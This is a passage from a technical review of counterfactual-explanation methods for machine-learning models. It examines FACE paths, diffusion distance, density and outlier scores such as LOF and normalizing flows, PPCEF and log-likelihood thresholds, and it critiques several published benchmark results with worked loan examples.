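The weight approximates the integral using only the density at the midpoint of each link. This works for short links but can be badly wrong for long ones. If a single link covered the whole of route one, its weight at $\beta = 1$ would be 2 or 20 instead of the correct length of 11, depending on which side of the change in density the midpoint fell.

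The rules apply to every link, so they constrain the whole path as well as its end. For example, a path cannot pass through a younger age and return to the present one. An applicant can also add personal rules, such as refusing to consider divorce, and the software only has to delete the links that break them. The drawback is that each rule leaves fewer links in the graph. Removing links between men and women splits the data into two separate graphs, and every further immutable feature splits them again.

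FACE always returns an existing record as the counterfactual, so at least one person has had that profile. But it cannot return anything nearer than the closest suitable record, and it may reveal that person's data to the applicant.

The counterfactual found depends heavily on the radius $\epsilon$. On a small artificial data set, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with a restrictive setting and relaxed it. In one version, a radius of 0.25 with 2 neighbours produced no counterfactual, 0.35 with 4 neighbours produced what they call a good one, and 0.80 with 10 neighbours produced a bad one. They judged this from plots, but real data with dozens of columns can't be plotted this way.

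*Simple Steps to Success* (2023), which presents a rival method, reports similar trouble with FACE's radius. With a radius of 1, FACE's success rate fell as low as zero on some tasks. A very large radius produced trivial paths with a single link. The researchers chose 3 after finding that non-trivial paths began to appear between 2 and 3.

According to *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), a small radius approximates the ideal path better, but the path may have an enormous number of steps, and people in sparse regions get no path at all. These people are likely to belong to underrepresented groups, and a benchmark that averages only over successes would leave them out.

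Memory also limits the sample size, since the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of records. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, estimate that a graph of 100,000 records would take up nearly 80 gigabytes. To save memory, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) runs FACE on only a fraction of the training data. Sampling widens the gaps between records, so a radius that suited the full data may be too small for the sample.

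### Diffusion distance

A shortest path can depend on very few records. If three unusual customers connect two large groups, FACE may route every path between the groups through those three records. Diffusion distance reduces this risk by considering all paths.

It imagines a random walk that moves from record to record, with nearby records more likely as the next stop. Let $P_t(x \to z)$ be the probability that a walk starting at $x$ is at $z$ after $t$ steps, and let $\phi_0(z)$ be the share of time a very long walk spends at $z$. Then

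$$D_t(x, x')^2 = \sum_z \frac{\bigl(P_t(x \to z) - P_t(x' \to z)\bigr)^2}{\phi_0(z)}.$$

Two profiles are close if walks from them tend to end up in the same places. (Domnich and Vicente (2024), in *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence*, describe the probabilities as running from $z$ to the two profiles, but the usual definition starts the walks at the profiles.)

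Suppose that there are only three records, the applicant and two approved profiles, P and Q, and that a long walk visits each equally often. The table gives the probabilities after $t$ steps.

| Walk starts at | Ends at applicant | Ends at P | Ends at Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The squared distance from the applicant is $(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/(1/3) = 0.42$ to P and $(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.36)/(1/3) = 1.86$ to Q, so the distances are 0.65 and 1.36. A thin bridge between two groups would barely change these distances, because few walks would cross it.

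The result also depends on the number of steps $t$ and the rule for choosing the next record. Domnich and Vicente adapt the rule to the local spread of the data, so the user mainly has to choose a number of neighbours. For categorical features, they count mismatches instead of using diffusion distance.

### Comparisons with ordinary distances

Domnich and Vicente built two versions of their method, CoDiCE, one minimising diffusion distance and the other MAD-weighted L1. Both versions also favour sparse changes and "directional coherence", meaning that each feature moves in a direction that would, on its own, help reach the desired prediction. For each of five data sets, they trained a logistic regression and explained its predictions for the first 100 test cases. The table shows the average distances for valid counterfactuals, with L1 covering only the numerical features.

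| Data set | Diffusion distance: diffusion version | Diffusion distance: L1 version | L1 distance: diffusion version | L1 distance: L1 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Breast Cancer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.18 | 1.22 |
| Adult | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| German Credit | 4.3 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| COMPAS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

The diffusion version scored better on diffusion distance in three of the five data sets, but its counterfactuals were between 1.7 and 6.5 times as far away by L1. On COMPAS, where L1 distance increased the most, diffusion distance did not visibly improve.

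The most awkward result is on Breast Cancer, where the version that minimises diffusion distance did slightly worse on that distance than the L1 version. Domnich and Vicente attribute this to a conflict with directional coherence, on which the diffusion version scored higher. The small gap could also be chance, since both versions found valid counterfactuals for only 60 people and the distances varied widely.

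FACE did poorly on diffusion distance. On Diabetes it averaged 1.64, compared with 0.67 for Growing Spheres, which ignores density. On Breast Cancer FACE averaged 2.91 and Growing Spheres 2.25. FACE can only return a real record, which may be far from the applicant, and this probably outweighs the benefit of a route through dense data.

Valero-Leal and colleagues compared path lengths more directly. They fitted a density to each of 15 real data sets, which had between 4 and 54 features, and drew new data from it, so they knew the true density of the new data. They compared their own methods, DAACE and BayesACE, with several versions of FACE and with the method of Wachter and colleagues. DAACE and BayesACE both search the whole space for a path, including points where there is no record. DAACE learns the density with a normalizing flow, and BayesACE with a Bayesian network, a simpler model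 whose structure people can inspect. Each method produced 5,400 counterfactuals under 24 combinations of settings, and the researchers measured every path against the true density.

DAACE found shorter density-weighted paths than FACE, even when FACE had the true density and DAACE had only its own estimate. FACE's graph allowed only hops between 1,000 sampled records, which seems to have made its paths longer. BayesACE and the version of FACE with a learned density performed similarly overall, with no significant difference. BayesACE did better when the penalty for sparse regions was low, and FACE did better when it was high.

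The version of FACE that weights links without a density estimator scored worse than the Wachter method on the density-aware score under almost all settings, even though FACE takes density into account and the Wachter method uses an ordinary distance. The comparison may understate how well that version performs, because Valero-Leal and colleagues linked all the records in their FACE graphs and relied on the penalty to discourage long links.

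The best paths were also surprisingly simple. A straight line was enough for both DAACE and BayesACE at the lowest penalty, and one or two intermediate points were usually enough at higher penalties. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a better endpoint rather than a more complex path.

The benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues includes FACE but scores only its destinations. On Credit with the linear model, FACE's average L2 distance was 0.387, three times that of the Wachter method. Its destinations were closer to real records, with an average distance of 0.112 to their five nearest neighbours, compared with 0.170 for the Wachter method. On COMPAS with the same type of model, FACE was worse on both scores, with an L2 distance of 0.220 against 0.162 and a neighbour distance of 0.046 against 0.027. FACE succeeded for 86% of people on Credit and 96% on COMPAS, and the Wachter method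 for everyone. The benchmark has no FACE results for Adult, its widest data set.

These figures are weak evidence of whether FACE achieves its purpose, since two final profiles with the same scores could be reached by very different routes. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* discards the route entirely, taking only FACE's final profile and applying the changes in random order.

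### Is a populated path an easier path?

Valero-Leal and colleagues describe the link between populated paths and actionability as a hypothesis. Their experiments assume the link instead of testing it, because they define a shorter density-weighted path as more actionable. The other comparisons don't test it either, because none of them follows the same people over time.

The data behind these methods are usually cross-sectional, meaning they record each person once, so they don't show how people's circumstances changed over time. A lender may have customers at every income between 30,000 and 45,000 even if none of them has moved from one end of that range to the other. Those customers could work in different occupations that people rarely move between.

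A region with no data can also be easy to cross. If the loan applicant sells a car and pays off 4,000 of debt in one day, the debt falls from 20,000 to 16,000 at once, so the lender's data would contain nobody partway through such a change.

The number of people in a state depends on how many enter it and how long they stay. If 100 people a year enter a state and stay for three days each, a snapshot of the data will include about one of them. If they stay for three years, it will include about 300. A dense region may therefore be one that people struggle to leave, such as long-term debt, and a distance based on density would treat paths through that region as shorter.

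Fermat and diffusion distances are the same in both directions between $x$ and $x'$, even though missing several payments is much easier than repairing the credit record afterwards. FACE's rules can forbid a change in one direction, but someone has to supply a separate penalty to make one direction harder than the other.

Valero-Leal and colleagues used data on 3,142 US counties from 2006 to 2010 to find ways of improving environmental quality. For Los Angeles County, BayesACE proposed changes that lowered a sociodemographic index by 1.9, while FACE proposed raising it by 0.6. Because BayesACE's path was shorter, the researchers concluded that raising the index while improving overall quality might not be possible. The data contain only one record per county, so their density can show that few counties combine a high index with good overall quality, but not that a county trying to achieve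 both would fail.

One better reason to avoid sparse regions is that some combinations of features are rare because they are impossible, so no one can follow a path through them. Another, which Poyiadzi and colleagues point out, is that models tend to be less reliable where they have little data, so an approval there may be a mistake that leaves the applicant with a loan they cannot repay. This second argument applies more to the destination than to the route, because the lender decides only when the person applies again. The route matters more when a change takes years and the person has to live with each intermediate stage. Even then, it is better to treat low density as a reason to check a suggestion than as a measure of effort.

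Researchers could test density-weighted distance directly using records of the same people in two different years. They could calculate the distance from each person's first profile to many possible later ones, and check whether it predicts the actual changes better than L1 or L2 does. Even a good prediction would show only which changes are common, not which are easy. Poyiadzi and colleagues left the comparison with people's actual changes to future work.

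## Scoring how well the suggested profile fits the data

Most benchmarks score only the suggested profile, not the route to it. That profile can be unrealistic even if each of its values is ordinary. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) explains a model that rates coffee quality. One suggestion for improving a Taiwanese coffee changes its origin to Colombia and its variety from Typica to Caturra, because Colombian farms in the data mostly grow Caturra and few grow Typica. A good plausibility score would penalise a Colombian Typica even if neither Colombia nor Typica is unusual on its own.

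Researchers score how well a suggested profile fits the data by measuring its distance to real records, running an outlier detector, or estimating its log-likelihood. These scores can rank the same counterfactual methods in opposite orders.

### Neighbours, outlier detectors and reconstruction error

The simplest score is the average distance from the profile to its $k$ nearest real records, $x^{[1]}$ to $x^{[k]}$:

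$$\text{NN}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\bigl(x', x^{[i]}\bigr).$$

A lower value means a better fit. The distance measure determines how categories count. Ahmed and colleagues use five neighbours. MOC, an earlier method by Dandl and others, uses one by default, so a single faulty record can make an unrealistic profile score well. For example, if a clerk entered an income of 1,000,000 by mistake, a profile very close to that record would get an almost perfect score. The score also improves as the lender collects more data, because the gaps between records shrink.

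The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a profile's isolation with that of its neighbours. Let $r_k$ be the average distance from a point to its $k$ neighbours, where each distance counts as at least the neighbour's own distance to its $k$-th neighbour. Then

$$\text{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x')} \frac{r_k(x')}{r_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(x')$ is the set of neighbours. If the neighbours are typically 0.1 apart and the profile is 0.3 from them, its LOF is about 3. If the neighbours are themselves 0.3 apart, its LOF is about 1. A value near 1 therefore means that the profile is no more isolated than the records around it, which can be true in a thinly populated region. Categories again count through the distance. Němeček and colleagues object that LOF, too, changes with the size of the data set.

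An isolation forest detects outliers without using distances. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value between the feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer cuts. In one common version, scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and negative scores indicate outliers. The researcher has to turn categories into numbers first, and if the codes are 0, 1 and 2, their arbitrary order affects which categories a cut can separate. Each cut also uses only one feature, so an odd combination of ordinary values can go undetected.

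An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximate copy from them. It learns to do this accurately for records like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual profile. The plausibility version of NICE uses this error. Categories usually enter as one-hot columns, so the network might rebuild "rents" as 0.7 renting and 0.3 owning. The error is not a probability, and some networks also rebuild unusual records well.

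### Estimating a log-likelihood

A density estimator assigns every possible profile a density or probability, and the score is the logarithm of that value. Estimators differ most in how they handle categorical features.

| Estimator | How it models the data | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Puts a small bump on every record and averages the bumps | Fits them poorly |
| Gaussian mixture | Adds up a limited number of bell-shaped clusters | Has no place for them |
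| Normalizing flow | Reshapes a simple distribution with a neural network | Needs them as continuous values |
| Variational autoencoder | Generates records from a compressed code | Fits them poorly, and gives only a lower bound on the likelihood |
| Sum-product network | Mixes groups in which sets of features are independent | Stores a probability for each category |
| Adversarial random forest | Does the same with the leaves of a random forest | Stores a probability for each category |

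Furman and colleagues add learned noise to each category's code so that they can use a flow on categorical data. Category 2 might become a number between 2 and 3, which the software can convert back to 2. The flow then has to learn abrupt steps between codes whose order is arbitrary.

A sum-product network avoids this. Suppose the lender's customers fall into two groups. In the first, with 60% of customers, 30% earn between 30,000 and 40,000 and 70% rent. In the second, the shares are 10% and 20%. Within each group, the network multiplies the two shares, and across groups it takes a weighted sum. The probability of a renter in that income band is

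$$0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.134,$$

with a logarithm of −2.01. If income and housing were independent across all customers, the probability would be only 0.11. A real network has many such layers.

An adversarial random forest instead finds its groups by learning to distinguish real records from crude synthetic ones. It then creates better synthetic records by mixing values within each leaf, and repeats the process until it can no longer distinguish them from real ones. At that point, the features within a leaf are close to independent, so the estimator can multiply their separate probabilities.

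### What a change of units does

Density is probability per unit, so its value depends on the units. If $y$ is a one-to-one transformation of $x$, then

$$\log p_Y(y) = \log p_X(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right|.$$

If the lender starts recording income in thousands, then $y = x/1000$, the derivative is 1/1000, and the log density of every profile rises by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. The ranking of profiles stays the same, but the new log densities are not comparable with the old ones.

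Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 has a similar effect. In the loan example, the ranges are 100,000, 50,000 and 20, so scaling adds $\ln(100{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 20)$, or 25.3, to every log density. A log density of −20 in the original units becomes 5.3. If a new customer made the income range ten times wider, every log density would rise by another 2.3. The sign of a log density therefore doesn't show by itself whether a profile is plausible, although Furman and colleagues mention the "positive log-density" of the Wachter method when they call its results more plausible than another method's.

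Taking the logarithm of income, however, which many analysts do routinely, can change the ranking. With $y = \ln x$ the derivative is $1/x$, so the log density rises by $\ln x$, which is larger for higher incomes. Suppose profile B, with an income of 36,000, has a density 1.2 times that of profile A, with 45,000. B's log density is then higher by $\ln 1.2$, or 0.18. After the transformation, A gains 10.71 and B gains 10.49, so A leads by 0.04, even though the customers, the two profiles and the true distribution are the same.

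A better estimator would not solve this problem. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021), argue that even a perfectly known density cannot identify anomalies without an assumption about how to represent the data. The problem affects only continuous features, because probabilities of categories have no units. The other scores can also change with the representation. Isolation forests and distances scaled by the range give the same result when income is expressed in thousands, but not when it is replaced by its logarithm, which changes the relative spacing of the values and so moves the forest's random cuts.

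### Density inside the search

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, build density into the search itself. Their method, PPCEF, minimises

$$d(x,x') + \lambda\Bigl[\max\bigl(0.5+\epsilon - f(x'),\,0\bigr) + \max\bigl(\delta - p(x' \mid y'),\,0\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's probability for the desired class, $\epsilon$ is a small margin, $p(x' \mid y')$ is the density of the profile among members of that class, and $\delta$ is the median density in the training data. Each penalty drops to zero once the profile meets its condition. The density comes from a masked autoregressive flow (MAF), a type of normalizing flow that models the features one after another. The researchers train the flow first, hold it fixed during the search, and set $\lambda$ to 100.

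As printed, the formula compares densities rather than their logarithms, so the penalty depends on the units. In HELOC, a home-equity credit data set with 23 features, real test records have an average log density of 28.67, which corresponds to a density of nearly three trillion. A shortfall on this scale would far outweigh the distance. Penalising the difference in log density would remove the dependence on units, because a change of units adds the same constant to both log densities and the constant cancels out.

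Wielopolski and colleagues compared PPCEF with five other methods on seven numerical data sets. CBCE builds counterfactuals from pairs of similar real cases with different outcomes, and CEGP moves towards a typical member of the desired class. Artelt and Hammer's method requires counterfactuals to have a minimum density under a Gaussian mixture. The other two, CEM and the Wachter method, appeared in earlier comparisons. The table shows the averages for a logistic regression on HELOC and on Blobs, an artificial data set with two features and three classes.

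| Method | Blobs: LOF | Blobs: isolation forest | Blobs: log density | HELOC: LOF | HELOC: isolation forest | HELOC: log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCE | 1.02 | 0.03 | −35.52 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 28.01 |
| CEGP | 2.43 | −0.07 | −9.08 | 35 million | 0.04 | 24.75 |
| CEM | 3.51 | −0.12 | −14.95 | 250 million | 0.02 | 12.37 |
| Wachter | 2.24 | −0.06 | −9.52 | 265 million | 0.03 | −15.09 |
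| Artelt and Hammer | 2.11 | −0.07 | −3.51 | – | – | – |
| PPCEF | 1.01 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 65 million | 0.07 | 32.42 |

Artelt and Hammer's method found no counterfactuals on HELOC.

### Why CBCE has the worst density on Blobs

CBCE's profiles on Blobs look like ordinary records by LOF and isolation forest, while CEGP's look like outliers. But CBCE's profiles are by far the least plausible of all by log density. Wielopolski and colleagues do not explain this, but the reason may be that log density measures fit with the desired class only, whereas LOF probably used records from every class.

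Blobs consists of three round clusters, one for each class. CBCE may often return a case from the class that is neither the original nor the desired one. Such a profile changes the model's decision and lies in a dense cluster, so its LOF is close to 1, but it is very far from the desired cluster. If half of CBCE's profiles were like this and the rest had the average log density of real test records, 2.58, the misplaced half would average about −74. An average that low is plausible because the log density of a round cluster falls with the square of the distance from its centre. An even split would also explain why 27% of CBCE's profiles reach the median density, since half of the correctly placed profiles would reach it, which is 25% of the total.

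CEGP's profiles probably end up between clusters, where they have few neighbours, so their LOF is high. But log density falls only a quarter as much at a point halfway to another cluster's centre as it does at that centre.

The scores may also diverge when the model misclassifies real records. On Moons, an artificial data set with two interlocking half-circles, CBCE's average log density was −5.81 with a logistic regression that is 85% accurate and 1.23 with a neural network that is 98% accurate. LOF was close to 1 both times. The flow learned each class from the true labels, so a real record that the model wrongly assigns to the desired class can look very unlikely for that class. This explanation is also an inference, and CBCE's results for the logistic regression varied a lot between test rounds.

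### How LOF reaches hundreds of millions

Wielopolski and colleagues note that almost all the methods struggle to get reasonable LOF values on HELOC and on Audit, a data set about suspicious firms. They give no cause, but duplicate records are a likely one. If more than $k$ records are identical, the distances between them are zero, and LOF divides by zero. The widely used software scikit-learn avoids this by adding $10^{-10}$ to the average distance. A profile 0.3 away from a block of duplicates then gets a LOF of $0.3/10^{-10}$, or 3 billion, while a profile identical to the duplicates gets 1.

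HELOC does contain such a block. Wielopolski and colleagues list 10,459 records in the full data set, and nearly 600 of them, about 6%, have the same missing-data code in every feature. If the Wachter method moved those records by its average L2 distance of 0.37 and left all the others with an ordinary LOF, the overall average LOF would be about 220 million, close to the 265 million in the table. This calculation assumes that the researchers kept these records and used this kind of software, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

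It is more certain that extreme values drive some of the averages. On Audit with the logistic regression, CEM's LOF averaged 8.28 million over five test rounds, with a standard deviation of 18.5 million. That is 2.23 times the average, and the highest possible ratio for five non-negative numbers is $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24, so nearly all of the average must come from one round. PPCEF's LOF on HELOC also fell from 65 million to 1.08 when the researchers replaced the logistic regression with NODE, a neural version of decision trees.

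Averages like these cannot rank methods. It would help to remove duplicates before the calculation, and to report the median and the share of profiles with a LOF above some limit. On HELOC, every method had a positive average isolation forest score, so by that measure none of them typically produced outliers.

### How much of PPCEF's lead is real?

With the logistic regression, PPCEF had the highest log density on six of the seven data sets and came second to CBCE on Audit. PPCEF optimises log density, so LOF and isolation forest are fairer tests. Its average LOF was the lowest on four data sets and third lowest on Audit, HELOC and Digits, a set of handwritten numerals. Its isolation forest score was the best on the same four and tied with CBCE's on HELOC. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on the density estimator, though log density overstates it.

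PPCEF's profiles also have a higher average log density than real test records on all seven data sets. The average is 32.42 for the profiles and 28.67 for real records on HELOC, a difference that corresponds to a density about 42 times as high. On Digits, the averages are 44.42 and 35.80. This follows from PPCEF's design, which pushes every profile up to at least the median density, while half of real records fall below it. Above the level of real data, a higher score means a more typical profile, but there is no reason to think the profile is more realistic.

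PPCEF's counterfactuals have higher density but are farther from the original profiles. On HELOC, their average L2 distance was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for CEGP. CBCE, which also had a high log density, averaged 0.82.

### The CEL benchmark

CEL, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026, covers 14 methods and 18 data sets. Two of its authors also worked on PPCEF. CEL's design removes both likely causes of CBCE's low densities. Its flow learns each class from the model's predictions instead of the true labels, and CEL turns data sets with several classes into two-class problems, so a counterfactual cannot land in a third class.

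Even so, the best method depends on the score. PPCEF and CCHVAE did well on log density, but CEL credits SACE with the "strongest manifold adherence", meaning its profiles stay closest to the regions where real data lie. Furman and colleagues tie this phrase to a score only once, in a passage about methods for groups of people, where they equate better adherence with lower LOF. SACE and CBCE appear to be the same method, because CEL and the PPCEF study cite the same publication for them. If so, CEL repeats the earlier pattern, in which a method that reuses real cases does best on LOF and one that optimises density does best on density. SACE's profiles are also much farther from the original inputs.

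CEL and PPCEF both estimate density with a masked autoregressive flow. Furman and colleagues justify the choice by citing the PPCEF study, which compared this flow with a kernel density estimator and two other flows, RealNVP and NICE (unrelated to the counterfactual method called NICE). On HELOC, real test records had an average log density of 28.67 under the masked autoregressive flow, 22.44 under the kernel estimator and about −21 under each of the other two flows.

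Training seems to have failed for RealNVP and NICE. On all seven data sets, their averages are within 2% of −0.92 times the number of features. That is the log density at the centre of a standard normal distribution, the usual starting point of a flow, so the two flows seem to have learned almost nothing about the data. The comparison between the masked autoregressive flow and the kernel estimator is more informative. The flow was only slightly better on Law, which has three features, but far better on Audit and Digits. Scoring CEL's saved counterfactuals with a second, properly trained estimator of a different type would show how much its rankings depend on the choice of estimator.

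### Tests against known distributions

On real data, a high score could mean that the profile is realistic or that the estimator is wrong. Researchers can tell which by using data generated from a known distribution.

Dandl and colleagues did this with three two-dimensional shapes and with Bayesian networks of 5, 10 and 20 features, some of them categorical. Several methods produced sets of counterfactuals for ten people from each data set, and the researchers checked how well two plausibility scores ranked each set by true likelihood. The median rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.84 for the density from an adversarial random forest and 0.69 for the Gower distance to the nearest record, a statistically significant difference.

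The distance score used only one neighbour, the setting most sensitive to a stray record, so using five might have narrowed the gap. The correlations also describe rankings within one person's set of options. That is the right comparison for a search, but a benchmark compares averages across methods, which the test did not cover.

Němeček and colleagues tested sum-product networks on eight Bayesian networks with between 4 and 223 variables. They trained on 10,000 samples from each and compared the estimated probabilities of 1,000 new samples with the true ones. The rank correlation was at least 0.96 for the seven smaller networks and 0.79 for the largest. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers trained five times on each network and kept the best result. The new samples were also ordinary records, whereas a counterfactual search may produce profiles in regions with little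 training data.

A second experiment tested the counterfactuals themselves. The researchers used three of the Bayesian networks, with 8, 37 and 76 variables, and ranked the methods by the true probability of their profiles. LiCE, with the median log-likelihood as its minimum, had the best average rank on all three. But the researchers ranked a method last whenever it failed to find a valid counterfactual. LiCE never failed, while the best rival methods without a solver succeeded for only about half of the people. Among people for whom every remaining method succeeded, LiCE ranked poorly on the largest network and still came first on the two smaller ones, though not by a statistically significant margin.

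The sum-product network had a rank correlation of 0.98 on ordinary records from that 76-variable network. Němeček and colleagues suggest that 10,000 samples were too few for a network with $2^{76}$ possible records. The search may add to the problem. If an estimator scores some profiles too high and others too low, a search for high estimates will tend to select the ones scored too high, even if such errors are rare among ordinary records.

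The averages for this network show that an estimate can be misleading. CCHVAE had the highest estimated log-likelihood, −7.38, against −8.59 for the nearest-neighbour version of FACE. But the true probability of FACE's profiles averaged 0.0015, five times CCHVAE's 0.0003. The averaging may explain part of this reversal, because a few very common profiles can dominate an average of probabilities but not of logarithms. FACE returns only existing records, so an estimator's errors cannot lead it to an impossible profile.

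### Uncertainty in place of distance

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes scoring plausibility by how uncertain the model is about a profile. It argues that nearest-neighbour distances and outlier detectors are makeshift substitutes for this uncertainty and may not suit the model.

The proposal separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as when similar borrowers sometimes repay and sometimes default. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. To estimate them, the researchers train $z$ models and compare their predicted probabilities $h_1(x), \dots, h_z(x)$. With $H$ for entropy, which is highest when both outcomes are equally likely,

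$$\text{total} = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{z}\sum_i h_i(x)\Bigr), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{z}\sum_i H\bigl(h_i(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}.$$

Suppose two models both give an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because the models agree. If one model says 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is 1 bit, but the aleatoric part is 0.29 bits and the epistemic part is 0.71. Such disagreement often means the models had few similar people to learn from, so a plausible profile should have an epistemic uncertainty close to zero.

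The researchers tested the idea with ensembles of 20 neural networks on nine data sets, after removing all categorical features. They compared searches for different properties, and those that explicitly kept epistemic uncertainty low came closest to real records. But a complete explainer based only on uncertainty scored poorly on plausibility, similarity to the original and sparsity. A second version that also penalised L1 and L2 distance scored much better on similarity and on plausibility, where it was comparable to DiCE. In practice, the proposal therefore supplements distance.

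The test was also poorly suited to the proposal because it scored plausibility by the distance to the nearest real record, the kind of measure the researchers criticise. A test on data with a known distribution, like the tests run by Dandl and colleagues and by Němeček and colleagues, would have been fairer.

One clear advantage of epistemic uncertainty over density is that, for a fixed set of models, it depends only on their predictions, so it stays the same whether the lender writes a profile's income in units, thousands or logarithms. Its main weakness is that models can agree where there are no data. The researchers show that linear models become more certain farther from the decision boundary, even in an empty region. All 20 models might predict approval with high confidence for an applicant with an income of ten million and two years of credit history, although the lender has never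 had such a customer. Low uncertainty therefore doesn't show that anyone could have the suggested profile.

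## How the log-likelihood threshold changes which method wins

A researcher can also set a log-likelihood threshold, discard every profile below it and return the nearest one that remains. This removes the need to decide how much extra distance a gain in plausibility is worth, but the choice of threshold can change which method ranks first.

### A minimum density as a constraint

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add one condition to the strict formulation of the problem:

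$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = \text{approve}, \quad \hat p(x' \mid \text{approve}) \ge \delta.$$

Here $\hat p(x' \mid \text{approve})$ is the density of the profile among members of the desired class, estimated with a Gaussian mixture, and $\delta$ is the threshold. A minimum on the density of the whole mixture is hard for a solver to handle, so Artelt and Hammer apply the threshold to each bell-shaped cluster separately. The profiles that are dense enough under one cluster fill an ellipsoid around its centre. The solver finds the nearest approved profile in each ellipsoid, and the method returns the nearest of these. Any profile that passes this test also meets the original condition, because one cluster's density never exceeds that of the whole mixture, but the test rejects some profiles that would have met that condition.

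Raising $\delta$ can never reduce the minimum distance. To prove this, write $S(\delta)$ for the set of profiles that the model approves and that have a density of at least $\delta$. If $\delta_2 > \delta_1$, every profile in $S(\delta_2)$ also belongs to $S(\delta_1)$. The nearest profile in $S(\delta_2)$ was therefore already available at the lower threshold, and

$$\min_{x' \in S(\delta_1)} d(x, x') \;\le\; \min_{x' \in S(\delta_2)} d(x, x').$$

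If no profile passes the higher threshold, the minimum on the right counts as infinite. The proof works for any distance, and for log-likelihoods as well as densities. It does not extend to other scores, such as the number of changed features, which can fall as the threshold rises.

In the loan example, suppose that profile A has a log-likelihood of −6, B has −4.5 and C has −3. Profile D is out because the applicant cannot shorten their credit history. With range-scaled L1 distance, the results are:

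| Threshold | Profiles that pass | Nearest | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | A, B, C | A | 0.15 |
| −5 | B, C | B | 0.19 |
| −4 | C | C | 0.60 |

A method that always returned B would give a point that is slightly too far away at the first threshold, exactly right at the second and a failure at the third. The distance also rises unevenly as the threshold gets stricter, by 0.04 at the first step and 0.41 at the second.

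Artelt and Hammer found the same unevenness on real data. They explained a softmax regression (a linear model for several classes) and a decision tree on five data sets, with and without the constraint. The constraint increased distance in all ten comparisons, as expected from the proof. On Iris, a data set of flower measurements, the median L1 distance for the softmax regression rose from 1.80 to 4.06, and the median log density improved from −34.55 to −0.75. On house prices with the decision tree, the distance rose from 0.01 to 14.92, but the log density improved only from −40.49 to −37.84.

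### When the explanation stops depending on the model

Artelt and Hammer also prove that a density threshold can make the model irrelevant. The nearest profile whose density among approved customers meets the threshold can be found without using the model. Every model that approves this profile gives it as the counterfactual, even if the models disagree about other profiles.

In the loan example, a threshold of −4 leaves only profile C. Two lenders whose models both approve C would give the applicant the same explanation, even if one refused the loan mainly because of income and the other mainly because of debt.

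The experiments fit this account. On Iris, the median distances for the two kinds of model were 1.80 and 1.19 without the threshold, and 4.06 for both with it. On handwritten digits, the distances with the threshold were also close, at 110.10 and 114.78. They stayed far apart on the other three data sets, for example 81.47 and 22.27 on breast cancer data, probably because the models there gave different predictions for the nearest dense profiles.

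Artelt and Hammer treat this result as convenient because it lets a solver drop one condition, but it is a drawback for an applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused them.

### Half of real records fail a median threshold

In their experiments, Artelt and Hammer set $\delta$ at the median density of the training records. The PPCEF and LiCE papers both cite them for the same choice, so the median looks more like a convention than a considered standard. About half of real records fall below the median by definition, so a method whose profiles were indistinguishable from real records of the desired class would score only about 50%.

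Wielopolski and colleagues score methods by the share of profiles that reach the median, and they call this share probabilistic plausibility. The table shows their results for a logistic regression on Law, the data set about law students. The spread is the standard deviation over five test rounds.

| Method | Share reaching the median | Spread | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
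| CBCE | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| CEGP | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Artelt and Hammer | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Wachter | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| CEM | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

PPCEF's search penalises any profile below this same median, so its perfect score mainly shows that the search worked. CBCE builds its profiles from real cases, and its 0.49 is about what real records would score. CEGP also scores 0.49 and has the shortest distance in the table, so on these data it produced fairly typical profiles without a density threshold.

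CBCE's standard deviation of 0.35 is suspiciously large. Each round tested hundreds of people, so the share would hardly have moved between rounds if they had all received different real cases. A spread this large would be expected if each round's result depended on about two independent cases, so CBCE may have given the same few cases to many people.

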